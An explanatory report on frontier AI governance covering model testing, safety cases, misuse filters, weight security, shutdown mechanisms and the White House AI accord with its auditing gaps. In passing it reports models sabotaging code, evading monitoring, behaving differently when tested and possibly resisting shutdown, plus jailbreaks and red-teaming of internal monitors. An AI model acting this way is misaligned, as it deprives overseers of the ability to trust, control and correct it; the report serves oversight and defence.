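Finally, outside testers need to be free to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much transparency as possible, so that readers can judge a test's quality and other testers can repeat it. It makes exceptions for details that would help attackers, such as test questions about weapons. METR's pilot report is a useful example of how to handle omissions. It states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they know what it is vouching for. METR takes no payment for this work and relies on donations, though companies give it free access to their models, which they could withdraw.

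Government institutes are in a stronger position than private testers, at least in Britain. Companies promised at Bletchley to give government testers access to their models, but were slow to do so. By November 2026, AISI was testing an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards removed. It had advice from an intelligence agency's cyber experts, which few private testers could get. But AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it isn't known whether rivals' models would do as well. AISI intends to test them.

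Britain belongs to a network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States that works on common methods of measurement. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name and published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) in July. Without common methods, a company that sells in ten countries could face ten different tests of the same ability.

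In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles testing before release, under arrangements that are still changing. The research institute Data & Society objects in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* that laboratory tests of a few frontier models are a "single point of intervention", and that many harms appear only once people use a system. It notes that CAISI has also called monitoring after release crucial. This is a good argument for supplementing testing before release, but not for reducing it, because a company cannot recall model weights it has already published.

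### Before internal use and after updates

A test just before public release comes too late for some risks, because staff may already have used the model for months, often giving it access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI did not let staff start using GPT-6 Astra internally until it had gone through a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tested the model's tendencies. OpenAI's framework also covers agents used only inside the company, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. Microsoft runs quick tests during and after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and does a deeper assessment if a model shows frontier capabilities.

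When a company uses a model internally, the tests that matter most change. Its engineers are unlikely to ask the model for help with a virus, so testing whether it refuses harmful requests is less urgent than testing whether it sabotages code, hides what it is doing or gets round the company's monitoring. METR reports that in 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks red-teaming some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This exercise tested the company's defences, which could fail even if every test of the model itself had been accurate.

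Updates can change a model's abilities considerably. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference alone is weak evidence, because two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such ten-attempt comparisons. The stronger evidence is that the newer version also completed an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was likewise 64% shorter than that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in September.

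Companies use various triggers for testing again:

| Who | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Any major update that could meaningfully improve a model's abilities |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new abilities or a material rise in performance |
| Microsoft | At least every six months |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Signatories of the EU code | Evidence that undermines the case for the model's safety; an updated report every six months for their most capable models |

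A rule that requires testing on a fixed schedule is easy to check but can miss a sudden jump in ability. A rule that requires testing when a model's ability increases is partly circular, because a company has to do some testing to learn whether it needs to test. The best compromise seems to be to run quick automated tests after each update, then slower ones if the scores rise. Safeguards need retesting too. For example, OpenAI checks that new versions still resist the jailbreaks that testers found in old ones.

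### How tests mislead

Tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities make it look safer than it is. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no login details, while a related model tuned for cyber work did the same task when asked. A tester who took the refusal as inability would have misjudged what that family of models could do. Adding a cheap piece of software was also enough to erase Booz Allen's ranking of which models were the most dangerous. AISI acknowledges that even GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy might have been successes with more time, more computation or different prompts.

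A test can also become too easy, or "saturated", so that the strongest models all score close to 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The gap may be partly because older flaws appeared in the training data and partly because the new ones are harder. RAND's researchers think capture-the-flag puzzles may be close to saturation and want tests with active defenders.

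Zero Energy took five months to build, and the strongest models saturated it the first time AISI used it. If ranges take that long to build and models improve this quickly, testers will often be short of tests that a new model can fail. They can then show that a model is dangerous, but not how much more dangerous its successor is.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are in a test and may behave differently there, as Bengio and colleagues found.

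### Safety cases

Because any one test can mislead, some researchers want companies to justify a release with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs already write them. Unlike a list of test scores, a safety case must explain each step from the evidence to the decision.

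Suppose a company wants to offer an invented model, Heron, through its own website. Its main claim is that Heron will not give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The simplest support would be an inability argument, that even without safeguards Heron lacks the knowledge. If tests show that Heron does have the knowledge, the company needs a longer argument:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
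|---|---|---|
| Heron refuses nearly all dangerous requests | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | A new universal jailbreak |
| Filters catch most of the answers that get through | Tests of the filters on harmful and harmless text | Users who split a request into innocent-looking parts |
| Staff close the accounts of people who keep trying | Drills and records of response times | Attackers who open many accounts |
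| Nobody can run Heron without these protections | Security tests | Theft of the weights |

All four claims must hold, and the other three depend on the last. A thief who copies the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without the filters or account checks. This is also why a safety case covers only a stated use. If the company later published Heron's weights, most of the argument would no longer hold, even though the model had not changed.

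Companies already produce documents that resemble safety cases. Under Microsoft's policy, staff must give executives a written case that the model's risk is low or medium after safeguards, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. Signatories of the EU's code must explain in a report why a model's risks are acceptable, and update the report if something materially undermines that justification. Anthropic has published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR, an outside organization, then reviewed.

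The format has weaknesses. The company that wants to release the model usually writes the case, and its staff will naturally look harder for supporting evidence than for flaws. A neat table can also hide how uncertain each entry is. If each of Heron's four claims had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only about 81%. Real safeguards overlap, so one false claim need not lead to disaster. But a company that relies on this overlap should say which safeguard would make up for the failure of another, so that reviewers know where to look first.

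## Safeguards, security and the ability to shut a model down

When tests show that a model could help someone cause severe harm, or can't rule it out, the developer has to add protections that keep ordinary users from getting at the dangerous ability and thieves from copying the model's weights. The developer also needs a way to shut the model down if those protections fail.

### Safeguards against misuse

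The innermost safeguard is the model's training. Developers reward the model for declining dangerous requests, which adds little to the cost of running it. But users can sometimes prompt the model into complying anyway, and anyone who can retrain it can remove its refusals.

Filters are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built its own. Staff sorted uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, clearly fine, and potentially legitimate but relevant to weapons. They generated artificial conversations of each kind, then trained language models on these conversations to block the harmful ones. Under a plan Anthropic published in 2024, the output filter updates its score while the model is still writing.

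At first these filters covered only biological weapons. Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that making such weapons is slow and error-prone, and that a model would mostly help through repeated exchanges over a long period. An attacker therefore needs a jailbreak that keeps working, and Anthropic concentrates on making those hard to find. The filters often hide single, widely available facts too, such as the chemical formula of sarin, but that isn't their purpose.

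Account checks apply to the user rather than to individual requests. Google DeepMind lists user verification and action against abusive accounts among the safeguards it may use. Verification makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, though it can't show what a customer intends.

Some people have good reasons to ask dangerous-sounding questions. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need much of the same information as someone making a weapon. Anthropic exempts some organisations from particular filters after checking that they are genuine, have basic security and have followed its rules. It continues to monitor them and can turn the filters back on. Companies can also widen access in stages, starting with a few trusted testers. Google DeepMind treats small, private releases as less risky and may skip its full capability assessment for some of them.

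Monitoring looks for misuse that the filters missed. It runs after the model's answer has gone out, so the company can use slower and more accurate models, but it can't block that answer. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic suggested having a cheap model scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Monitoring also shows how often the filters fail and how often they block harmless requests. It can conflict with privacy, because some business customers don't want the developer to keep their data. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

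As a last safeguard, staff can restrict use of a model by closing an account, tightening a filter or removing a feature for everyone. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it aims to strengthen its filters within days to weeks. One method is to have a language model write many variations on the attack and train a filter to block them. In Anthropic's research, this made similar attacks much less successful but helped less against unfamiliar ones.

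### When layers help

Companies use several safeguards together because each one fails sometimes. How much a second filter adds depends on how often it fails on the requests that the first one missed:

share that gets through = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose users send 10,000 harmful requests and each of two filters misses 5% of them.

| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Gets through both | Requests |
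|---|---|---|
| 5% (errors are independent) | 0.25% | 25 |
| 40% (errors partly overlap) | 2% | 200 |
| 100% (both fail on the same requests) | 5% | 500 |

In the last row, the second filter adds nothing. Two filters trained on the same examples will probably share some blind spots. Safeguards that use different information are more likely to fail in different cases, so an account check or a review of a user's whole history may add more than another filter of the same kind. Attackers make the overlap worse because they reuse whatever worked before.

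More layers also block more harmless requests. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of these, together they block between 1% and 2%. Even a rate this low matters because harmful requests are presumably very rare. If only ten requests in a million are harmful, a filter with a 1% error rate blocks about 10,000 harmless ones to catch at most ten harmful ones. This is a good reason to keep filters narrow and to exempt vetted researchers.

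### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic turned on stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring the protections, and finding out would have taken longer. The company also wanted to have them working before they became necessary, and to learn from running them. It reserved the right to turn them off if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

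Filters blocked some of users' legitimate requests and used extra computing power. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, near the low end of the 5–10% that its policy had anticipated.

Anthropic reported that tests before launch suggested the filters could "substantially reduce jailbreaking success" for a "moderate" amount of extra computation, but its account of the launch gave no figure for either. Outside hackers, paid for what they found, and other testers still discovered a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it had found ways to fix. This is fair evidence that the filters made misuse harder, but it doesn't show how much harder or whether they ever prevented an attack.

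### Who might steal a model

A thief who copies a model's weights skips nearly all the expense and can use the model with no filters or monitoring. RAND (2024) illustrates the saving with GPT-4, which cost an estimated $78 million to train but less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) to run. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

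RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. These methods include exploiting software flaws, bribing employees, tampering with suppliers and a military takeover. A thief needs only one method to work, so a company can't make up for a weak defense against one by spending more on defending against another. RAND then defined five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

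| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
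| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on data output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the measures in SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that no more than a few dozen staff should have access to the weights, which others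 considered unnecessary or unworkable.

Frontier models are so large that a company can slow the theft of their weights by limiting how fast data leaves its secure systems. If a model's weights filled two terabytes, for example, a thief could copy them in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take about 23 days, and staff would have a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic has introduced early limits of this kind. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about them, with some calling them extremely useful and others arguing that they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

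Anthropic also requires two-party approval for access to model weights. An employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary permission from a second person. A criminal who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

### The levels that companies promise

Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+ for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

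Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological and similar weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. That seems incomplete, because a more skilled thief could pass the weights on. For cyberattacks, the company accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but judges that stronger security would not justify the lost innovation, partly because defenders can automate too. Its security levels are also only recommendations, and it may accept a lower one if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what rivals apply to similar models. The company aligns itself with RAND's goals but not RAND's specific measures, which makes its claims harder to check.

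ASL-3 is close to SL3, although Anthropic does not define it by a RAND level. It is meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. Unlike SL3, it does not cover some of the most dangerous insiders, namely employees who have, or can request, access to systems that handle the weights. It also does not cover states that target the company specifically. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. It mentions SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, although it also promises to fund ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. When it rewrote the policy in February, Anthropic said that some of the strongest safeguards it had once envisaged, such as robust protection against misuse by states, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve alone.

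OpenAI's framework is less specific in the passages that METR quotes, which call for "appropriate security controls" while a High model is under development.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind promises security that would stop a capable, determined state from stealing a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Their security may well be better than they promise, but outsiders can't rely on that.

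### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post, lists what was exposed:

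| Exposed | Not exposed, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Meeting notes, pay and job offers | Model weights |
| Internal chats about advanced models | The code of its AI systems |
| Some customers' and partners' contact details | Customers' messages to its models |
| Basic user account records | The models' replies |

Anthropic said that Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral argued that flaws in ordinary office software can endanger the most advanced companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken the programme's rules and not fully disclosed what it did. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another company who reviewed the findings for the newspaper,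 thought the problem was serious and common, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The weights, which ASL-3 security is mainly meant to protect, stayed safe. But the internal chats matter too, because rivals can learn from them how to build better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting this kind of knowledge. Such knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is scattered across documents, code and people's memories, and a short conversation can reveal some of it.

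### Safeguards inside the company

When a company uses a model internally, the risks are that an employee misuses it, or that the model sabotages code or interferes with the training of its successor.

The internal safeguards listed in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 include automatic reviews of how staff use its coding tool and checks on proposed code changes. By the time its models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, saying that companies at that stage should have controls strong enough to restrain their most privileged engineers and even the chief executive.

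Google DeepMind's rules depend on the type of risk. If a model could help users build weapons, the company requires safeguards against misuse before outside release but not before internal use. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address the risk of misuse by its own staff. If a model may be able to get around basic oversight, Google DeepMind periodically assesses high-risk internal uses and may monitor the model's written reasoning. Neither rule requires these safeguards during further development, though the requirement to secure the model's weights still applies.

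A company that monitors only the models it considers dangerous can miss one it has underestimated, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Stopping a model

A company may need to stop anything from a single conversation to a whole training run, and each kind of shutdown leaves something else running.

| What has to stop | Who can stop it | What may still be running |
|---|---|---|
| One answer or account | Automatic filters or safety staff | The service for everyone else |
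| The public service | The developer, with any cloud companies that host the model | Copies inside the developer |
| Internal use | The developer's managers and engineers | Training |
| A training run | The developer's research leaders | Earlier saved versions |

Signatories of the Paris Call promised mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Company policies mostly deal with the decision to halt or release a model, and less with how to shut one down. In a policy passage quoted by METR, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's framework requires internal approval before release but gives little detail about how staff would stop a model that was already running. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in 2026, which at least shows that a company can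 interrupt work on its most important models.

To stop a model completely, the company must know where every copy is. RAND lists five settings where weights may be in use: training, research, internal deployment, services offered to the public, and the premises of other organisations. An inventory of these copies helps prevent theft and also makes a shutdown possible. A copy on a customer's own computers is the hardest to stop, because the company may need the customer's cooperation.

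A model might also resist being shut down. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to cover this possibility, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). A shutdown mechanism is of little use if the model has permission to change the software that operates it, so the controls need to be inaccessible to the model. Staff also need the authority to use them quickly. Managers have a reason to hesitate, because a sudden shutdown will harm customers who depend on the model.

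### Once the weights are public

None of these measures work for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can delete the original file and forbid further use, but it can't control the copies people already have. RAND notes that there is then no point in securing particular copies.

A model loses most of its safeguards against misuse when its weights are published, just as it would if they were stolen. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that passing the safeguard tests in its ASL-3 standard might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore judge the model by what it can do without safeguards.

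Publishing a model's weights lets researchers examine it directly and lets organisations use it without sending their data to a foreign company. In his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, Ashwini Vaishnaw called "responsible openness" essential for India and the Global South. The case for publishing is easy to accept when a model is well below any dangerous threshold, but closer to a threshold the benefits have to outweigh a risk that the developer can't reverse. Google DeepMind's framework allows it to publish weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, but does not specify how it would compare them.

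Google DeepMind may apply weaker security to a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. This is sensible for a single model, but like OpenAI's clause about competitors, it lets the least cautious developer lower the standard for everyone.

A company that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can offer the model through its own servers first, watch for several months how people misuse it, and publish the weights later, since it can't take them back once they are published.

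## Internal control teams, outside auditors and boards

A safeguard can stay broken for a long time if no one checks it. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised at the White House to have several groups of people check one another's safety work. Their document is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.

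### Six signatures and four layers

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any company from outside the United States. All six had also made the Seoul commitments, but the other fourteen companies that made those commitments did not sign the Accord. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and, six weeks later, the Paris Call.

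The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. Mascellino describes four layers:

- Controls on the model. The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
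- An independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This plan covers how to supervise safety work more than what the work must achieve. As Mascellino describes it, the Accord has no limit on risk and gives none of the four groups the power to stop a release.

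### A monitor that stops recording

A hypothetical fault shows how the layers should work together. The company that makes the AI model Heron lets copies of it write code on five equal computer clusters. A monitor checks the record of everything the copies do and flags about 40 suspicious actions a day for staff to review. One night, a software update cuts off the records from one cluster.

The flags fall to about 32 a day, and nothing looks wrong. If flags arrive at random, about one day in nine would have 32 or fewer even with all five clusters working.

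The controls should catch this within hours. For example, engineers can plant a harmless fake violation on every cluster each hour and set an alarm to sound if the monitor misses it. Software can also take away Heron's permissions whenever its records stop arriving. But the company may have added the fifth cluster later without setting up the fake violations there.

The internal team should find that gap by comparing a list of all the clusters with a list of those sending records. It could also count the flags over a longer period. In ten days the monitor would raise about 320 instead of the usual 400, a difference too large to be due to chance.

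If the internal team misses the fault, the outside auditor may not arrive for months. To find the fault, the auditor has to start from the clusters' own logs and look for each action in the monitor's records. Picking actions from the monitor's records and checking that it handled each one properly can't reveal the fault, because the missing actions aren't in those records.

The size of the sample matters too. If the fault lasted one month of the year, it affected a fifth of a twelfth of Heron's actions, or one in 60. The chance that a random sample of 25 actions contains none of them is

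(1 − 1/60)²⁵ ≈ 0.66, or 66%

An auditor would need to check about 180 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If the internal team reports a missing log twice and managers put off the repair until after a launch, the board committee should find out, even though it won't discover the missing log itself. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Better monitoring software would not have solved that problem, but a committee that heard directly from the internal team might have.

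| Group | What it should catch | What it can do about Heron's release |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who run the controls | The missing records | Halt Heron on one cluster, if managers have given them the authority |
| Internal team | The cluster with no alarm | Report to managers and the board committee |
| Outside auditor | A past gap in the records | Criticise the company in its report, or resign |
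| Board committee | Managers who delay the repair | Whatever the full board has empowered it to do |

In most companies the chief executive can stop a release, and the full board can overrule the chief executive. A board committee can overrule the chief executive only if the board has given it that power. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. The Accord would be stronger if it required every signatory to give a board committee this power.

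Even a committee with that power depends on whoever elects the directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a director who defied him could lose the seat at the next election.

### The first deadlines

On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. They agreed on five deadlines, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

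| Each company will | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

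The last of these is the weakest, because companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The order of the dates is also awkward. Companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. The committees may meet on the day the standards are due, when there will be little compliance to review. The early dates may still help, because an auditor hired before the standards are final can point out that a draft standard would be impossible to test. But the standards are "internal", so each company may set its own minimum.

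The statement also describes the auditor's job differently from the Accord. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like running one of the controls. This may just be loose drafting, but if the companies take it literally, auditors could end up assessing their own work.

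As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published deadlines also don't cover fixing the faults they find or publishing their reports.

### Lessons from banks

Many banks organise their controls in "three lines". The first is the staff who take the risks, such as those who approve loans, and who are responsible for staying within the rules. The second is the risk managers and compliance officers, who set limits and watch the first. The third is the internal auditors, who examine both and report to the board, so that they don't depend on the managers they criticise.

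The Accord has fewer separate roles. Heron's engineers correspond to the loan officers, but one internal team seems to do the work of both the risk managers and the internal auditors. A team that helps design the monitor in March will find it hard to criticise that design in June. A company could avoid this by splitting the team in two. The Accord allows this but, as Mascellino describes it, does not require it.

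Banks also have government supervisors, who can read confidential reports and restrict what a bank does. No one has comparable power under the Accord. Supervisors matter because all three lines can fail together. Wells Fargo had all three while its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers may never have authorised. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its controls, and it lifted the restriction in 2025.

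### Lessons from company accounts

American rules on company accounts are an even closer model. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Managers of listed companies must assess their own controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, sets its fee and receives its reports. Clayton used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these rules.

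The Accord adopts these roles from financial reporting but leaves out most of the rules that govern them. Financial auditors check a company's figures against published accounting standards. The company must tell investors about any serious weakness in its controls. A public oversight board inspects the audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing. AI auditing doesn't yet have equivalent standards, disclosure requirements or oversight.

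Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this sort of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may audit would probably bring it business. Her question is still a good one, because a careless audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for problems.

Financial audits fail too, even with all these rules. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before €1.9 billion of its cash turned out to be missing. According to the Financial Times, EY went three years without checking directly with a Singapore bank that was supposed to be holding money for Wirecard. An auditor would make much the same mistake by accepting the records of Heron's monitor as proof that the monitor worked.

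### What an auditor must see

To check Heron's monitor properly, an outside auditor would need at least:

- a complete list of Heron's copies, including those used only inside the company
- original logs from every cluster, which the auditor collects directly
- the monitor's code and settings, and permission to plant fake violations without warning
- records of what staff did about serious flags
- the internal team's reports, including any that managers disputed
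- private conversations with engineers

This is much more than a tester needs to measure a model's abilities. In a January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. The difference matters for the Accord because a signatory could call either one an audit.

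At present, companies decide how much of this to show. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the strongest outside work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which rely on whatever access they can negotiate. A paid auditor's contract makes access more secure than an informal arrangement would, but the company helps to write its terms.

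Qualified people are also scarce. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", because they are so complex. He has a point, but the difficulty is a better reason to train auditors than to do without them. Large accounting firms know how to trace records and test procedures, but few of their staff could judge whether a monitor would detect sabotage. Specialist evaluators can judge that, but have less experience of auditing a whole company. Six companies looking for auditors in the same four weeks will probably need both kinds.

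### Who pays, and how independence fails

Under the December deadlines, the company hires its own auditor and will presumably pay it. This is normal in finance, and its dangers are well known. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen stood to lose both if it upset Enron's managers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to another partner after five years.

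AI auditors could easily end up in the position of Arthur Andersen, which sold consulting services to Enron while auditing its accounts. The few firms that understand frontier models may also want to sell developers tests, security advice or software. A group that takes no fee, such as METR, avoids that pressure, but a developer can still withdraw its access to the models. Staff who hope to work for a developer one day also have a reason to judge it leniently.

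The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a way to reduce these pressures in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the results can't be attributed to the common fund alone. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging an AI monitor. But the six signatories could copy the arrangement without waiting for a law, by paying into one fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

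Rival developers could also check one another, since they have the skills and don't need a fee. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Each would have an interest in finding faults in the other's product, but both may choose to be lenient if they expect to keep testing each other. Such tests would also cover only public models, which leaves out most of what the Accord's auditors are supposed to examine.

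### Why there is no settled standard

Auditors usually ask whether a control operated as planned and whether the plan was adequate. Heron's missing records are a failure of operation, which anyone with the right logs could confirm. Suppose instead that the monitor records everything but recognises only half of sabotage attempts. To decide whether that is acceptable, an auditor needs a standard for how many attempts a monitor may miss, and nobody has settled on one.

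Measuring the miss rate is difficult because real sabotage is rare. Testers have to invent examples, and a model may behave differently if the examples look like a test. The right standard also depends on what else would catch the sabotage and how much damage it could do, both of which vary between companies. A standard that takes two years to write may also describe monitors that developers no longer use.

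Existing certificates avoid most of these problems by checking something easier. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess its risks and review its own performance. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company is organised, but it isn't meant to show that a particular monitor would stop a particular model.

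The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They know the systems best, but they would also be writing the rules for their own audits. Outside the Accord, California in September became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

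The body that writes the standard should probably not also check compliance with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticizes a federal testing plan that gave both jobs to one body. It objects that no outside experts would be able to catch that body's mistakes. The same objection would apply to a group of developers that wrote the standard and chose the auditors.

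### The dispute over "morally binding"

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Safety advocates answered that a morally binding promise is not the same as an enforceable one, The News International reported in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The Accord mentions no consequences for a company that ignores it. It also names no auditors, as Human Resources Director noted in *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

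In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, also described the promises as voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, was friendlier to the document in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He considered it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

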